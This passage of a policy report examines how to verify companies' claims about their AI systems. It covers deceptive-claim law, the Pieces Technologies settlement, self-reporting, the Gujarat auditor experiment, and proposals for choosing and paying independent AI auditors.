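OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it did by reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, and used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for taking so long to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

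OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. An outsider would need that evidence to judge the claim. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends what an incident report should include and what companies should keep for investigators who ask. For a breach of R3, the bank should keep the full trace.

### When a false claim is unlawful

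Breaking a voluntary policy is usually not illegal in itself, but falsely claiming to follow it can be. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Since the late 1990s the FTC has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Banking regulators enforce a similar rule against banks.

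For the bank, much depends on the wording.

| Public statement | If nobody reviews the refusals |
|---|---|
| "A person reviews every loan refusal" | False and specific, so probably deceptive |
| "Our policy requires a person to review every loan refusal" | Literally true, but customers may reasonably take it to mean that reviews happen |
| "We use AI responsibly" | Probably too vague to be the basis of a case |

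The FTC has applied the same principle to claims about AI's accuracy. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing showed it was 53% accurate on general content.

False statements to investors can break securities law. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data. As with audits, vaguer statements carry less risk for the company. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims over the insurer's code of ethics because the code's statements were too general to rely on.

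The September 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies shows how far such a case can go towards establishing whether a company's claims are true. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and it had written more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas alleged this figure was "likely inaccurate" and may have violated the state's consumer-protection law.

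If the rate is per summary, supporting it would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, by the rule of three. Checking them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours. If the rate is per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, it would allow one severe hallucination in every 5,000 summaries instead of one in 100,000. A hospital can't interpret the figure without knowing which rate Pieces meant and what counts as "severe".

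The settlement addresses that second problem better than the first. Pieces must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. If it only explains them, the public may learn how Pieces defines its hallucination rate but not whether the rate is accurate. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World (2024), but the settlement imposed none. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately, and the settlement did not establish whether it had.

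California has a more direct rule for the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required them to publish a safety framework and barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law covers catastrophic risks from advanced models, so it wouldn't help a customer whose bank had lied about R4.

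### Making self-reports more reliable

Despite these weaknesses, self-reports have advantages over outside audits. They cost little because the bank already has the logs and staff. They can also cover all 200,000 monthly conversations, including those with rare violations that a sample of 299 would almost certainly miss. And a company that reports a problem can start fixing it before an auditor arrives.

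Some evidence from other industries suggests that voluntary reports can be informative. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American companies that reported their own breaches of environmental law and promised to police themselves. The companies' compliance and environmental performance later improved. But these companies had admitted violations, so the result is no reason to trust a company that reports none.

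A city could easily remedy the null compliance problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it considers them exempt, to explain why. An employer that failed to respond would then be in violation, and the city could punish one that gave a false explanation. The bank could similarly publish how many conversations it counted as mentioning hardship and how it identified them.

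Spot checks would make the figures more trustworthy. Suppose the bank reports that it fails 1% of hardship customers, and a regulator rereads 60 of those conversations at random. If the regulator investigates whenever it finds three or more failures, it would catch a bank with a true rate of 10% about 95% of the time. It would investigate an honest bank only about 2% of the time. The regulator must draw the 60 from the complete log, not from the bank's own list of hardship cases.

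The penalty for lying has to be large enough to deter a bank that may not be checked. If the regulator checks one bank in five each year, a lying bank has about a 19% chance of being caught. If lying saves the bank $1 million a year, the fine must exceed about $5.3 million to make honesty cheaper. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 for a year's violation of Local Law 144. A bank that reports its own failures should also pay much less than one that conceals them, or it will have little reason to look for them.

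Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. At the bank, a loan officer would know within a week that nobody was opening the files of refused applicants, which an outsider could easily miss. Employees are less useful for R4, because a customer whose hardship the assistant fails to recognise may never be noticed by anyone.

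Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. California's act protects some developers' employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the act, and Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of that law. Such protections generally cover reports of illegal conduct, so an officer who revealed only that the bank had broken its own policy might not be protected. A deployer could cover such reports by promising in its policy not to punish anyone who reports a breach to the auditor or regulator.

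Suppose these measures led 95% of failing banks to look for the problem and 95% of those that found it to report it. If 80% of those that looked still found it, 72% of failing banks would report the problem, and the share of banks with clean reports that were failing would fall from 43% to 22%. Most of the remaining error would come from banks that looked honestly and found nothing. Better judges and more careful sampling can fix that, but heavier fines can't.

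## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better judges and larger samples help only if the auditor is free to use them and report the results. An auditor is *independent* to the extent that the audited company can't influence the result. At the bank, the auditor's independence depends on who holds six powers.

| Power | How the bank could use it to get a better report |
|---|---|
| Selecting the auditor | Hire a firm with a reputation for leniency |
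| Paying | Offer more work next year if this year's report is good |
| Setting the scope | Leave R4 and R5 out of the audit |
| Granting access | Hand over transcripts but not traces |
| Publishing | Keep a bad report private |
| Dismissing | Replace an auditor who finds violations |

A consumer group that tests the assistant without being invited has all of these powers except access, while a hired firm may have only access.

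The power to set the audit's scope is the easiest to overlook, because a competent and honest auditor can write a misleading report that contains nothing false. Suppose the bank asks an auditor to check only conversations in which customers use the words "financial hardship". The auditor draws a random 299 of them, finds that the assistant transferred every customer, and correctly reports a failure rate below 1%. The bank then announces that an independent audit found its assistant transfers more than 99% of customers in hardship. In the earlier example, the assistant failed 15.8% of them, mostly people who only hinted at their problems. The auditor should therefore report which customers the audit left out and who made that decision.

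### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 a court order had required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater.

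The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

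The experiment covered 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

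The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

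Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

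The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the group was subject to all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have worked, because an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

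Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not started the on-site rechecks four years later. Without rechecks, the regulator can't easily tell whether auditors have stayed honest. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but made no changes.

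### What carries over to AI audits

The conflict of interest certainly carries over. Duflo and colleagues believed it existed in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

Rechecking an audit should be easier for AI than for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, so a repeat measurement can differ from the first even when the first was honest, whereas a logged conversation stays the same. If the bank's auditor wrongly passed 30 of 299 hardship conversations, a second auditor who reread a random 60 would find about six of them on average, and would almost certainly find at least one.

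However, factory auditors use standard instruments and numerical limits, and no instrument measures hardship. Two honest auditors can disagree about the same conversation, so a bonus for matching a second auditor's judgment might reward guessing that person's opinions. Auditors would need the detailed rulings described earlier before anyone could fairly pay them for accuracy.

Regulations fixed what Gujarat's auditors had to measure, so the experiment also doesn't address narrow scope. If the bank could still exclude R4 from the audit, assigning its auditor at random would not help hardship customers. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but a bank that breaks its own voluntary policy may face no penalty. An accurate report might then change nothing unless the auditor can publish it.

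### AIUC-1 and the White House Accord

AIUC accredits the auditors who assess companies against its own standard, AIUC-1, and each company chooses among them. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but the rest still compete for clients who want to pass. AIUC also has a commercial interest in companies passing. Its insurance business may give it a reason to reject bad agents, because an insurer has to pay for their mistakes. That incentive is weak for R4, since a customer who never reached a person is unlikely to file a claim.

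The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves even more to the companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of oversight for the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour.
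2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is useful because the auditor's findings reach people who don't run the controls. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also covers only developers, so it wouldn't require anything of the bank.

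Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule requiring qualified assessors. The objection is still sound, because without such a rule a company could choose an undemanding assessor.

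*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers would not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluators would keep full editorial control.

These terms cover payment and publication but leave open other ways to influence an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, for not covering evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers at AI companies, and for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason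 to write a lenient report even if the company pays nothing. Money also remains a problem because many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

### Five remedies

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. But requiring an outside audit doesn't settle who selects or pays the auditor, and the main proposals differ on those questions.

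| Remedy | Who selects the auditor | Who usually pays | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public authority, by lot | Companies, through a common pool | The authority, if the rules say so |
| Public accreditation | The company, from an approved list | The company | Often the company |
| Licensed verification organisations | The company, among licensed organisations | The company | The organisation, under its licence |
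| State inspectors | The state | Taxpayers or a levy on companies | The state |
| Auditor liability | The company | The company | Often the company |

Random assignment has the best evidence, but it needs many interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to take part than the experiment could use, but few firms can examine both a language model and a bank's lending procedures, and a lottery might pick a firm that can't do either. A new auditor also needs time to learn the bank's systems. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings.

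Public accreditation addresses the shortage of skill more directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI auditing and related services as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification. The Starmer government published that plan, and it is unclear how much of it the current government will keep. In the EU, a think tank called interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators of general-purpose models.

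However, accreditation improves auditors' skills more than their incentives. Gujarat's regulator had certified all the auditors in the study, and they still filed false readings when the plants hired them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would provide funding as well as accreditation. That could weaken auditors' financial tie to the companies they audit, as long as the companies can't withdraw the money after a bad report.

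Under the third remedy, the state licenses private *independent verification organisations*, which certify AI systems against set requirements. Some proposals give certified companies legal protection. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Companies would then have a strong reason to seek certification, and the organisations would have an equally strong reason to attract them with easy tests. Bond issuers choose and pay credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. If the same happened with AI, an injured customer could lose in court because of a lenient certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people,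 and cites New York City's hiring law as one whose scope was too narrow.

The state could revoke the licences of lenient organisations, but it would have to recheck their work to find out which ones were lenient. It would need its own skilled inspectors to do this, and perhaps they should do the audits themselves.

Government examiners at the OCC already inspect banks. Bank fees fund the agency, so a company can pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector. A current federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and public employment doesn't guarantee careful work, as the state audit of New York City's enforcement of its hiring law suggests. Fees can also corrupt public supervision if companies can choose their supervisor. In 2007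 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to a rival federal agency that depended on fees from the lenders it supervised.

The last remedy is to make auditors pay for the harm that careless reports cause. This needs no new agency, and an auditor who could lose a lawsuit has a reason to resist pressure from a client. But lawsuits are slow. The PIP breast implant fraud came to light in 2010, and a Paris appeals court held the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, liable to some of the victims in 2021. Liability could also make audits narrower. A firm that fears lawsuits over R4 can agree to count transfers but decline to say whether the bank treats hardship customers properly. Small firms might be unable to afford insurance, which would leave fewer auditors to choose from.

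All five remedies depend on audits that measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but stresses how hard it is to build tests that measure what the assessor intends. An independent auditor with a poor test will still produce a poor result, though the client won't have skewed it.

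Mandatory audits would also cost small companies proportionally more. An audit needs the same 299-conversation sample however small the log is, so a credit union with a tenth of the bank's customers would pay about ten times as much per customer for the same assurance. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive process. A regulator could fund audits through a levy based on the number of conversations. It could also accept 59 clean conversations from small companies, but this would protect their customers less because it only supports a 5% bound on the violation rate.

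No law requires an audit of the bank's five rules, so for now the bank would have to give up some of its powers voluntarily. It could pay three years' fees in advance to an industry body, which would draw an auditor by lot from firms that have done no other recent work for the bank. The contract would cover all five rules, guarantee the auditor access to the traces and let it publish the results. If the bank dismissed the auditor early, the auditor could publish the reason. A second firm would recheck a fifth of the sample. Since banks would fund the industry body, a consumer group should help decide which auditors qualify for the draw.
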